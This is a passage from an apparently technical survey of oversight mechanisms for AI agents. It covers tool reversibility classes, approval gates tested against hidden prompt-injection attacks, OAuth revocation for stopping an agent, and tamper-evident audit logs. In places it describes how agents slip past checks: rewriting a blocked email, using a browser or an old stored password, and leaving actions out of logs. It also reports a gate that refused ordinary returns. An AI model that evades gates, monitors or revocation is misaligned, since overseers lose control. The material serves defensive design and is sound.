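The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 333 are in R0 (changes nothing), 115 are in R4 (irreversible), and 88 are in the three classes between. So more than half of the tools that change anything are classed as irreversible. These classifications are draft judgements made with AI assistance.

The Model Context Protocol already lets toolmakers label their tools with four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. The protocol warns that software should not trust these hints unless it trusts the server, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. *L3M* avoids part of this problem by working out a tool's class from its declared effects, and it will not start if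 a tool claims to be more reversible than those effects allow.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the makers' labels for 481 tools into their own classes, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 of them. The label gave the higher class in 85 cases and the lower in 33. For ten tools that the registry counts as irreversible, the maker's label translated to "no effect". All 13 R2 tools in the comparison were classed differently because the labels cannot express compensation. For 61 tools, the difference determined whether the gate would involve a person. The comparison does not establish whether the label or the registry was right in a given case.

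The approval gate in the earlier replay was the session guard, and the attacks were instructions hidden in material that the agent read. The guard would have stopped all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to an action, and it would have asked 1,904 questions in the harmless runs. A simpler rule, which asks before every call that changes something, would have stopped 18 attacks and asked 1,895 questions. Eleven more attacks for nine more questions looks like a very good bargain, but there are several reasons for caution:

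- All 11 extra attacks came from one test setting, a simulated Slack workplace chat. If web retrieval counts as ordinary reading and not as a possible leak, the guard also stops only 18.
- In that setting, the guard asked 47 questions in 21 harmless runs, compared with 34 under the simpler rule. That is 38% more. The small overall increase comes from averaging over settings where the guard changed almost nothing.
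- In another 18 runs the attack succeeded, but the researchers could not tie it to a particular action, so they left those runs out.
- A replay doesn't reveal whether a person would have refused the request, or what the agent would have tried next.

The class ratings behind these numbers are uncertain. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the registry for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. For 139 of the tools he approved a rating that an AI had proposed, so his review wasn't an independent check. He disagreed mostly with labels in the middle of the scale. He agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. Mistakes in R1 matter most, because an agent may make R1 changes first and tell someone afterwards.

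### Searching for an undo before acting

*POLAR* takes a different approach, which is to look for a way back each time an agent wants to change something. A person first writes down, for every tool in a domain, which other tool could reverse or compensate for its effects. Before a call runs, the software works backwards through these relations, checks them against the current state of the database and tries to assemble an inverse sequence, meaning a series of calls that would undo the proposed ones. Each step gets a score φ between 0 and 1:

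- an exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the relation;
- an effect that can be undone only under a certain condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise;
- a compensating action scores w(1 − loss), where the loss stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee;
- an action that uses something up for good, or that affects the outside world, scores 0.

The sequence as a whole scores as low as its weakest step:

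φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

The software blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, with a confidence of 0.95, a flight change that loses 10% of its value scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and goes ahead. If the loss is 20%, the score is 0.76, and the software blocks the change. A single call that sends something outside reduces the whole sequence's score to 0, even if the other steps are easy to reverse.

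The researchers tried this with six AI models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task reward, which reflects how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, five of the six did worse, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, the software most often blocked the call for returning delivered goods. When a customer asks to return a pair of shoes, the difficulty of reversing the return is a poor reason to refuse it.

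Even the airline gains don't establish that the search is useful. No airline tool had an exact inverse, so a version that accepted only exact inverses refused nearly every change. It still gained 0.087 over its own baseline, about the same as the full version's gain of 0.080 over its baseline, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Weaker models may simply have done better when something stopped them from making changes. The software also never ran an inverse sequence, so each one is only a prediction that recovery would work, and carrying out an undo with many steps brings further problems.

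*POLAR* and the registry share the weakness of relying on what someone has written down about each tool. If the person who wrote the relations forgot that a refund tool also emails the customer, the search can find a plan that appears to undo everything but doesn't. The search improves on a fixed class by taking the current state into account. Combining the two might help, but Waghmare and Sufi did not test this.

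### The reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* offers a single number for a whole task. The reversibility ratio of a task T is

ρ(T) = (available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (all available tools)

Suppose an insurer's claims agent has eight tools. Five look things up, one edits drafts, one sends letters and one makes payments. If the drafts can be restored, six of the eight tools are reversible, a ratio of 0.75. The insurer can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, and can raise it by removing an irreversible tool or adding a way to reverse its effects.

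The ratio is based on the idea that past actions limit how far an agent can change course, since better planning cannot recall a settled payment. *Revisable by Design* derives from this that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n that are costly or impossible to undo. For the claims agent, that would be five in every 20. But this follows only if the agent uses its irreversible tools at least in proportion to their number. In 20 actions, an agent with a ratio of 0.75 could look things up 19 times and send one letter, which is one irreversible action, or it could send 20 letters.

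Counting calls can give a very different picture from counting tools. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined 998,481 calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21% of the tools are R4. The two figures cover different tools and use different definitions, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with agents spending most of their time reading and editing. Anthropic's own model, Claude, labelled each call without seeing the rest of the task, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering.

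The experiments in *Revisable by Design* give the ratio mixed support. An agent worked through a simulated task, such as planning an event. Partway through, the user changed the instructions in a way that conflicted with something the agent had already done. A separate copy of the agent's AI model scored the final result from 1 to 5.

| Reversibility ratio | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
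| Agent that knew about the change from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Agent that went back to just before the conflict | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Difference | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

A late change caused little trouble when every tool was reversible and much more when some were not. But as the share of reversible tools fell further, the difference shrank, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of the theory would predict. The share may be a fair sign that a task contains actions the agent can't undo, but it is a poor guide to how much trouble they will cause.

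### Reversibility and severity

Reversibility is the share of a loss that someone can repair, and severity is the size of the loss before any repair. These are r and L in the earlier loss formula, so an attempt to undo the action leaves a loss of L(1 − r). A meeting reminder sent to the wrong colleague has an r of 0, but if it wastes a dollar's worth of her time, the loss is only a dollar. A payroll error that causes $200,000 of losses still leaves a loss of $10,000 if the company repairs 95% of them.

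Anthropic rated the risk of its customers' calls separately, from 1 to 10. Calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 and automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, even though developers can often restore the previous version of an application and nobody can unsend a reminder.

A gate that considers only reversibility or only impact will make predictable mistakes. *POLAR* considered only reversibility and refused ordinary returns. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a rule that required approval only for high-severity actions needed just 1,087 approvals in the harmless runs, but it stopped only nine of the 29 attacks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes gates that rate each action on both reversibility and impact. They block some actions, allow low-risk ones automatically and send the rest to a person. The ratings have to be fine enough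 to let safe actions through, but a very detailed scheme is hard to maintain.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on time. When the claims agent cancelled the patient's payment on Tuesday night, the insurer could still restore it, so the cancellation on its own would probably have counted as R1. Under the suggested policy, the agent would have cancelled the payment first and notified someone afterwards. If nobody had read that notice by Friday, the rent payment would still have bounced.

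## Withdrawing an AI system's authority to act

Suppose a claims handler notices the misread exclusion on Wednesday night, while the insurer's agent is processing the next batch of claims. Correcting the first patient's file can wait an hour, but the agent is still closing other people's files. The insurer has to revoke the agent's authority, and the time this takes depends largely on how the software holds that authority.

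### Accounts, tokens, scope and expiry

The agent has an account in the insurer's identity system. To use it, the agent's software must send a credential, data that proves a request comes from that account. Many organisations use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program act for a person or an organisation without their password. An authorization server issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to each request. The claims database and the payment software check the token before carrying out the request.

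Each token has a scope, which lists the permitted operations, such as reading claims or cancelling payments, and usually an expiry time. The agent sends an access token with its requests and uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. Both tokens depend on a grant, which is the record that the insurer authorised the agent.

Revocation is harder if the agent works under an employee's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, warns that outside services often can't distinguish an agent from the user it acts for. To stop such an agent, the insurer might have to lock out the employee too. South recommends tokens that identify both the person who granted authority and the agent using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way to build this on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID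 Connect, a related standard for logging in.

### From the decision to the first refused action

If the night manager decides to stop the agent, four things have to happen:

1. The manager withdraws the grant, and the authorization server stops issuing new access tokens to the agent.
2. The server invalidates the access tokens it has already issued, if it can.
3. Every service that accepts those tokens finds out. Here that means the claims database, the payment software and an outside company that prints the letters.
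4. The agent sends its next request, and the service refuses it.

The fourth step can happen at different times in different services. The database may start refusing the agent at 10:05 while the printing company keeps accepting its letters until 11:00, so the insurer has to wait for the slowest service.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised the request that invalidates a token. A program sends the token to a web address called the revocation endpoint. The authorization server checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it. This should take effect immediately, but some servers may be notified later than others. A server must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. If a server can't revoke access tokens, the agent can keep working until its current one expires.

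The server's reply can also mislead the manager, because the server sends the same success code for a token that was already invalid and had nothing left to revoke. If the manager pastes in the wrong string, the manager may get a success code while the agent's real token still works. A refused request in each service's log is better evidence that the agent has stopped.

### Getting the news to every service

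Some access tokens are self-contained, so a service can check one without contacting the authorization server. This is fast, but the service can't tell when someone has revoked the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as one answer. Once the manager withdraws the grant, the agent can't renew its token and loses access when the current one expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how a service can also check online, with the authorization server, whether a token is still active. If the server can't tell, it should reply that the token is inactive. The service may store the reply and reuse it to save time, but Richer warns that a revoked token can still work while the stored reply is in use. Very sensitive services can turn this storage off.

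With pushed signals, the authorization server or another identity system sends services a notice of the revocation. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of its Shared Signals Framework and a companion specification in September 2025. Until then, there was no global standard for sending services security updates after a login, although sessions often last days or weeks. The companion specification, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines a message for reporting a revoked session and covers "robotic users" as well as human ones.

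The table compares the methods for an agent that takes two actions a second, all day, at one service. The five-minute and 30-second values are examples.

| Method | Longest delay after withdrawal | Actions in that time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token that lasts five minutes | 5 minutes | 600 | 288 renewals a day |
| Revocation endpoint alone | Almost none, or the rest of the token's life if the service never checks | Depends on the token | A link between the server and each service |
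| Status check, with answers stored for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 | Up to 2,880 checks a day |
| Status check before every action | Almost none | About 0 | 172,800 checks a day |
| Pushed signal | The time to deliver and process the message | Depends on delivery | Every service must subscribe and respond |

A pushed signal may not arrive immediately. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft set of requirements for products that exchange these messages, allows services to collect messages at intervals instead of receiving them at once, and this is the default if a service doesn't choose. A product can also comply without supporting session revocation, because it needs to support only one of three uses. The insurer should therefore test whether its printing company refuses an agent after a signal, even if the product is labelled as compliant.

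These methods work best together. If the insurer uses both pushed signals and five-minute tokens, most revocations take effect quickly, and a lost message delays revocation by at most five minutes.

### How many actions get through

The insurer can estimate its exposure, meaning the number of actions the agent takes after a fault begins:

exposure = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time for revocation to take effect)

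At two actions a second, the agent takes 1,200 actions in a total of ten minutes. In the next table, one or more of the times are different.

| Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to take effect | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1,200 |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 610 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 840 |
| 4 hours | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 28,930 |

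Faster revocation nearly halves the exposure in the second row. In the last row it makes little difference, because a five-minute delay would have added only 590 actions to almost 29,000. An insurer that learns of errors mainly from appeals is much closer to the last row, so better monitoring would probably help it more than faster revocation.

The formula counts all actions, including correct ones. If the fault affects 1% of them, 1,200 actions include about 12 wrong ones. The type of error matters more than the count, because 12 cancelled payments do more harm than 12 misspelt letters.

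For very fast agents, even a few seconds' delay in revocation can be too long. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds, pausing campaigns and moving money. He suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations. If a token permits 200, the agent can take at most 200 more actions with it, however long revocation takes. The drawback is that an agent working properly at two actions a second would need a new token every 100 seconds.

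### Agents that delegate to other agents

The claims agent may hand parts of its work to sub-agents, such as one that reads policies and one that writes letters. Each sub-agent needs a credential derived from the claims agent's own. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires that delegated permissions never exceed those of the delegating party. It also recommends time limits on each delegation.

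Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, expresses this as an intersection. If C₁ to Cₙ are the unexpired permissions of each party in the chain, the last agent's authority is

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Suppose the manager has permission to read claims, update them and send letters. The claims agent has permission to read and update claims, and the letter agent has permission to read claims and send letters. In practice, the letter agent can only read claims, because the claims agent doesn't have permission to send letters and so can't pass it on. If the insurer removes the claims agent's permission to read claims, the letter agent loses it too, provided that the software rechecks which permissions all three share for each action.

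How an agent obtains the derived credential affects whether the insurer can cancel it. In OAuth token exchange, the claims agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token for its sub-agent. This adds a delay, but the server has a record of the token and can revoke it more easily. Other formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent make a narrower copy by itself. If a sub-agent then makes another copy for an outside company's agent, the insurer may not know that the copy exists. South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved" and recommends operation limits partly for this reason.

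Revoking too much authority can also stop unrelated work. The letter agent might also serve the complaints department, whose letters would stop if the insurer shut the agent down. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a design called VERA that can cut a single link between agents. The shared agent stays available as long as another independent line of authority remains valid. This design is suitable when the claims agent is at fault. If the letter agent is at fault, the insurer has to cut every link and, in South's view, may also need to delete the agent's identity, since a revoked agent can keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems.

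Work on common standards for AI agents is at an early stage in the United States. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project on the subject. The paper is about how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November 2026 talk on next steps.

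### Work already under way

Suppose the agent handles each denial by recording it, cancelling the payment, closing the file and then sending the letter. If the services start refusing the agent's requests just after it cancels the payment, the patient gets neither the payment nor the letter, so she doesn't know there is a decision to appeal. The same problem can occur when the agent's token expires normally during a long task.

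The insurer could let the agent finish the current claim and refuse it any new ones. At two actions a second, the agent would finish in about another second. That makes sense if the insurer is stopping the agent for maintenance. If the agent is misreading policies, letting it finish means another wrong denial, so it is better to stop it immediately and give the half-finished claim to a person. An immediate stop is also safer when an attacker may have stolen the token.

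Revoking an agent's authority also removes its authority to repair its own work. An agent that can no longer write to the payment system can't reinstate a payment it has cancelled. The insurer therefore needs a separate account for repairs, controlled by its staff or by different software, and has to set it up before anything goes wrong.

Tallam lists six measures milder than a complete stop: pausing the agent, escalating to a person, narrowing its permissions, modifying a request, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling back a completed action. In the example, the insurer could remove the agent's permission to cancel payments but still let it look up policies. Tallam timed a working version of the decision software at a few millionths of a second per decision, but did not test the full design on live agents.

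Revocation can't stop some actions that are already under way. If the printing company has accepted a batch of letters, it may print them without checking the agent's token again, so someone has to cancel the batch separately. Makers of control software promise to stop more of these actions. Agent Governance Protocol's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a page of product documentation, claims that one revocation cancels the sub-agents' tokens and makes all requests in progress fail before they reach the payment processor. But in the page's sample code, the processor checks the approval for the purchase and not the token behind it, so a purchase that the software approved just before the revocation might still go through. Payment mandates have their own expiry dates, which limit this risk but don't remove it.

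### Why the check must be outside the model

The manager could also type "stop closing files" into the agent's instructions. The model would often comply, but the insurer shouldn't rely on that. The model receives the order as text, along with the original task and whatever the agent has read since, which may include an attacker's hidden instructions. The order may also arrive after the model has requested its next action, and it may never reach the agent's sub-agents.

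If the claims database refuses a request, the request fails whatever text the model produces. South recommends using one piece of software to intercept each request and a separate one to decide whether the insurer's rules allow it. Tallam's design also blocks an action unless every part of the check clearly approves it. As a result, a breakdown in the checking software can stop every agent in the company, including those that work properly.

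The check has to cover every route the agent can take. Agents that operate a web browser click the same buttons as a person, and South points out that they bypass the usual controls on requests between programs. To stop one, the insurer may have to end the browser session or shut down the machine. An agent can also get around the check by using an old password in a configuration file, because revoking the agent's token doesn't change the password.

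### The cost of false alarms

If a monitor can automatically revoke the agent's access, the decision takes almost no time, but the monitor will sometimes stop an agent that is working correctly. Suppose it checks the agent once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. Over 100 days, it makes 144,000 checks and raises 144 false alarms. If there is also one real fault and the monitor catches it, one of the 145 alarms is real.

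An automatic stop is then worthwhile only if catching the real fault saves more than the cost of 144 needless stops, which is €28,800 at €200 of staff time each. If the monitor only holds payment cancellations, and each needless hold costs €10, the threshold falls to €1,440. It therefore makes sense to let the monitor apply a narrow, cheap restriction at once and leave the full stop to a person. If that person takes five minutes, an agent that performs two actions a second can perform up to 600 more, but it cannot cancel a payment in that time.

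For the ordinary web applications that Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind, a mistaken revocation does little harm, because the application only has to ask the user for permission again. An agent that processes claims at three in the morning has no user to ask, so the work stops until somebody arrives, and patients due payment that day may have to wait.

### Who may stop the system

Under the OAuth revocation standard, a program can revoke only its own tokens. The owner of the data can withdraw the grant, and the authorization server can invalidate tokens to deal with a security threat. If an outside claims firm runs both the agent and the authorization server, the insurer might have to telephone the firm and wait, even though the agent is spending the insurer's money. The wait adds to the exposure, so the insurer has good reason to demand a contract that lets it stop the agent directly.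 The patient has no way to stop the agent, and a system that anyone could stop by objecting to a decision would rarely run. But several complaints about the same exclusion should at least reach someone who can stop it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to override or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no time limit for the halt. Like the other main high-risk duties, it will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, and it may never cover the claims system in the example.

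Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to supply a stop button, and Article 26 requires the deployer to have someone competent to use it and to suspend a system that presents a risk. A stop button takes far less of that person's attention than approving every action would, but they have to be willing to press it. The officials who could have ended Australia's Robodebt scheme didn't need a faster way to stop it, but they let it continue for almost three years after its problems were apparent.

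Restarting the agent calls for a stricter rule than stopping it, because a mistaken stop causes a backlog, but a night manager who restarts the agent too early, perhaps to clear that backlog, causes more wrong denials. The insurer could let any of several people stop the agent but require two to restart it, including one who has checked that it now reads the exclusion correctly.

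## What an audit trail must record and how it is protected

Before anyone restarts the claims agent, the insurer has to find out which exclusion the agent applied to which claims, and then identify the patients it wrongly refused. Both tasks depend on what the software recorded at the time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action.

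| Condition | The auditor's question | How it could fail in the patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The log has a call to the payment software, but not which payment the agent cancelled |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | The log has the cancellation, but not that the payment software refused the first attempt and the agent tried again with another reason code |
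| Checkable policy | Did the action follow the rules? | No entry gives the name of the person who approved the cancellation |
| Traceable responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | The entry names the sub-agent that cancelled the payment, but not the claims agent that gave it the task |
| Protected evidence | Can anyone trust the record? | An employee can edit the log without leaving a trace |

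A log can meet any four of these conditions and fail the fifth. It can also look more complete than it is. If a log has an entry for all 100 cancellations in a week but each entry lacks two of the five details an auditor needs, the log contains only 60% of those details.

The two conditions that existing tools neglect most are covering the whole run and protecting the evidence. Suppose an approval gate blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and the second version goes through. An auditor who sees only the second version can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the rule. If the log has no approval step, the auditor can't tell whether the step never happened or the software failed to record it. Markers at the start and end of each step might settle this, but Nian and colleagues regard it as an open problem.

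### One missing field

Suppose the insurer requires a staff member to approve any cancellation of a payment above €1,000 before the agent carries it out. To check that this rule was followed, an auditor needs the payment amount, the approver's name, and the times of the approval and the cancellation.

| What the auditor finds about approval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A named employee approved it at 22:58, and the agent cancelled the payment at 23:10 | The agent followed the rule |
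| The list of approvals is complete, and this cancellation is not on it | The agent broke the rule |
| The software has no field for approvals | Undecidable |

In the last row, it makes no difference whether the log has ten entries or ten million. Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. Let F be the set of fields needed to check a rule. If some field f in F is missing from every entry that could help to decide the rule, then

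verdict = ⊥

where ⊥ means that nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied. The word "every" is important. If the cancellation entry doesn't name the approver but a separate approval entry does, the auditor can put the two together, provided that both carry the same claim number.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is awkward for the insurer, which has to choose the fields before anything goes wrong. It also applies only to rules that a program can check mechanically. No list of fields will settle whether a letter reveals too much about a patient's health, because that is a matter of judgement.

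The approval field needs care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the only evidence of approval is a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The firm's policy requires a permission recorded by the authorization server, which has none for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. For another email, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. The auditor has to call that case undecidable, because a permission may have existed even though the log doesn't show one.

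The record must also tie the approval to the details of the action. An entry with only "payment change approved" doesn't show whether the employee agreed to cancel €40 or €4,000. According to Zhao and colleagues, a draft internet standard for agent identity has the same weakness, because its minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. Even a perfect record can't establish that the employee understood what they were approving.

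### What each entry should contain

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action. Applied to the cancelled payment, they might look like this:

| Field | Content for the cancelled payment |
|---|---|
| Intent | The agent proposed to cancel the €4,000 payment on claim 1225 |
| Policy evaluation | Version 7 of the insurer's rules allowed it |
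| Human approval | None |
| Execution | The exact command that reached the payment software |
| Effects | The payment left Friday's queue |
| Context provenance | Fingerprints of the policy and exclusion list that the agent had read |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | The claims agent gave the task to the payment sub-agent |

For this patient, the context field matters most. The cancellation followed correctly from the denial, so the first five fields look normal. A reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the exclusion the agent applied with the text it read.

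Some causes of a bad decision arise well before it is made. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings it had, and who approved its release. Many organisations keep these facts in several software tools and old emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping them in one log, together with records of training, testing and changes of settings. Approvals and temporary exemptions from the rules would have their own entries.

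The two kinds of log complement each other because the one Ojewale and colleagues describe tracks a model over its lifetime, while the one in *Agent Flight Recorder* tracks an agent's actions. If someone at the claims firm had changed the agent's instructions on Monday, the first log would help explain why the denials began on Tuesday, and the second would list the affected patients.

Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a simulated attack in a log and searched for the one safety check related to it. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search of the matching field returned just the correct entry. The researchers wrote both the attack and the searches, so investigators of a real incident might benefit less.

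### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the previous entry's hash. Real logs often use SHA-256, whose results are too long to check by hand, so this example uses a toy rule: multiply the previous hash by 10, add the number in the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 0.

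| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read claim 1225 | 0 | 61 |
| 2 | Applied exclusion 14 | 61 | 42 |
| 3 | Cancelled a payment of €4,000 | 42 | 55 |

For the second entry, 61 × 10 + 14 = 624, and dividing 624 by 97 leaves 42.

Suppose an employee hides the mistake by changing exclusion 14 to exclusion 41. A verifier, a program that recalculates every fingerprint from the beginning, gets 61 for the first entry, which matches the log. For the second it calculates 61 × 10 + 41 = 651, which leaves 69. The log still has 42, so the verifier reports that someone has altered the second entry.

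If the employee also changes that 42 to 69, the second entry looks correct, but the third still gives 42 as the previous fingerprint, so the verifier reports a broken link between the two entries. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, reports the first break it finds and whether the cause is an altered entry, a wrong link or a gap in the numbering.

The employee can still succeed by recalculating the third entry's fingerprint as well. It becomes 34 (69 × 10 + 4,000 = 4,690, which leaves 34), and the whole chain passes the check. The only difference is that the chain now ends in 34 instead of 55, which nobody will notice unless someone has kept the old value elsewhere.

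Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the first two form a valid chain on their own. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening biological designs made by AI agents, has this weakness in its own log. According to its documentation, a shortened chain looks just like one that was always short, so its verifier accepts a final fingerprint and an entry count stored elsewhere. Replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has cut it short only if the auditor knows where it should end, so Ojewale and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that an auditor can confirm this by replaying it.

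The toy rule also gives a payment of €4,097 the same fingerprint as one of €4,000, so a forger could swap the amounts. For SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

### Signatures and outside copies

The logging software can digitally sign each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry hasn't changed since. An employee or intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the secret key can no longer recalculate the chain without the verifier noticing. But the insurer has the key and can rewrite the log and sign it again, so the patient still has to trust the insurer.

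Outside anchoring reduces that need for trust. At regular intervals, the insurer deposits its latest fingerprint somewhere it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service, a public log of the kind already used for website certificates, or a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers). If the insurer had deposited the fingerprint 55 on Tuesday night, it couldn't present a chain ending in 34 on Thursday. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only that anchoring shows the record existed at that time and nobody has changed it since. Anchoring doesn't show that the record was accurate to begin with.

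Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers one at a time on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They also sealed the events in batches of 100 with a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one fingerprint stands for the whole batch. The insurer can then prove that an entry belongs to a batch by providing about seven fingerprints, without revealing the other 99 entries.

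| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With sealed batches | With outside anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two different histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers tried each kind of tampering at ten places in the log. The hash chain did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry linked to it. The sealed batches did detect them, but this works only if the forger can't replace the seal too. The bottom row would matter most in a dispute, because an insurer could show the patient one history and the regulator another, and each would pass every check by itself. A reader could tell which is the original only by comparing them with a fingerprint deposited outside the system.

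Even with anchoring, an intruder can rewrite whatever the insurer has recorded since the last deposit. The claims agent takes two actions a second, so depositing in batches of 100 would limit this exposure to 50 seconds of records and require 1,728 deposits a day. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, that costs about $4 a day on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or nearly $12,000 on Ethereum itself. The insurer might not need a blockchain. A blockchain is most useful when two parties in a dispute never agreed on whom to trust, but an insurer and its regulator can agree on a timestamping service in advance.

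### Events that never reached the log

None of these protections can prove that the software recorded every event. Zhao and colleagues show why by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email that nobody approved and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their fingerprints and signatures, so an auditor who has only the agent's log can't tell which history is real or confirm that a person approved every email.

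Disproving such a claim takes much less evidence, because one unapproved email is enough if the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs a second record, kept by someone outside the agent's control, that would have included any unapproved email. At the invented firm, every external email must pass through a mail gateway that keeps such a record. The gateway's record lists four emails with attachments, while the agent's correctly signed log lists three. The auditor still can't be sure that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

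The insurer already has other records it could check the agent's log against. If the log lists 20 cancelled payments for Tuesday and the payment software lists 21, someone should look into the extra one. The printing company's count of letters could also be used, as could the receipts that some payment systems issue for purchases by agents. Zhao and colleagues also report on a preprint, *Hearsay*, in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

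*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, puts separate recording programs at the points where an agent calls its model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to its memory or delegates a task. Each program numbers its entries, so an auditor who finds entries 56 and 58 but not 57 knows that one is missing. An action that bypasses the recording program gets no number, so it leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and do not promise a complete log. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that an unmodified recorder was running, which would make it harder to switch the recorder off unnoticed.

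Records can also disappear when nobody is cheating. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log that several programs wrote to at once. When actions came one after another, the log was complete. With simultaneous writers, it lost entries without any warning:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

If eight copies of the claims agent shared such a log and the lost entries were spread evenly, about six of the 20 wrong denials each night would be missing from it. An insurer using the log to find the affected patients would write to about 14 of them and believe it had reached them all.

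Jing fixed the problem by letting only one program write at a time and making sure each entry reached the disk before the next one started. Losses fell to zero in five repeated tests at every level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Some damaged entries could still go unnoticed because the software skipped any line it couldn't read, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them. He ran all the tests on one machine, so loss rates elsewhere could be quite different.

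### The cost of recording

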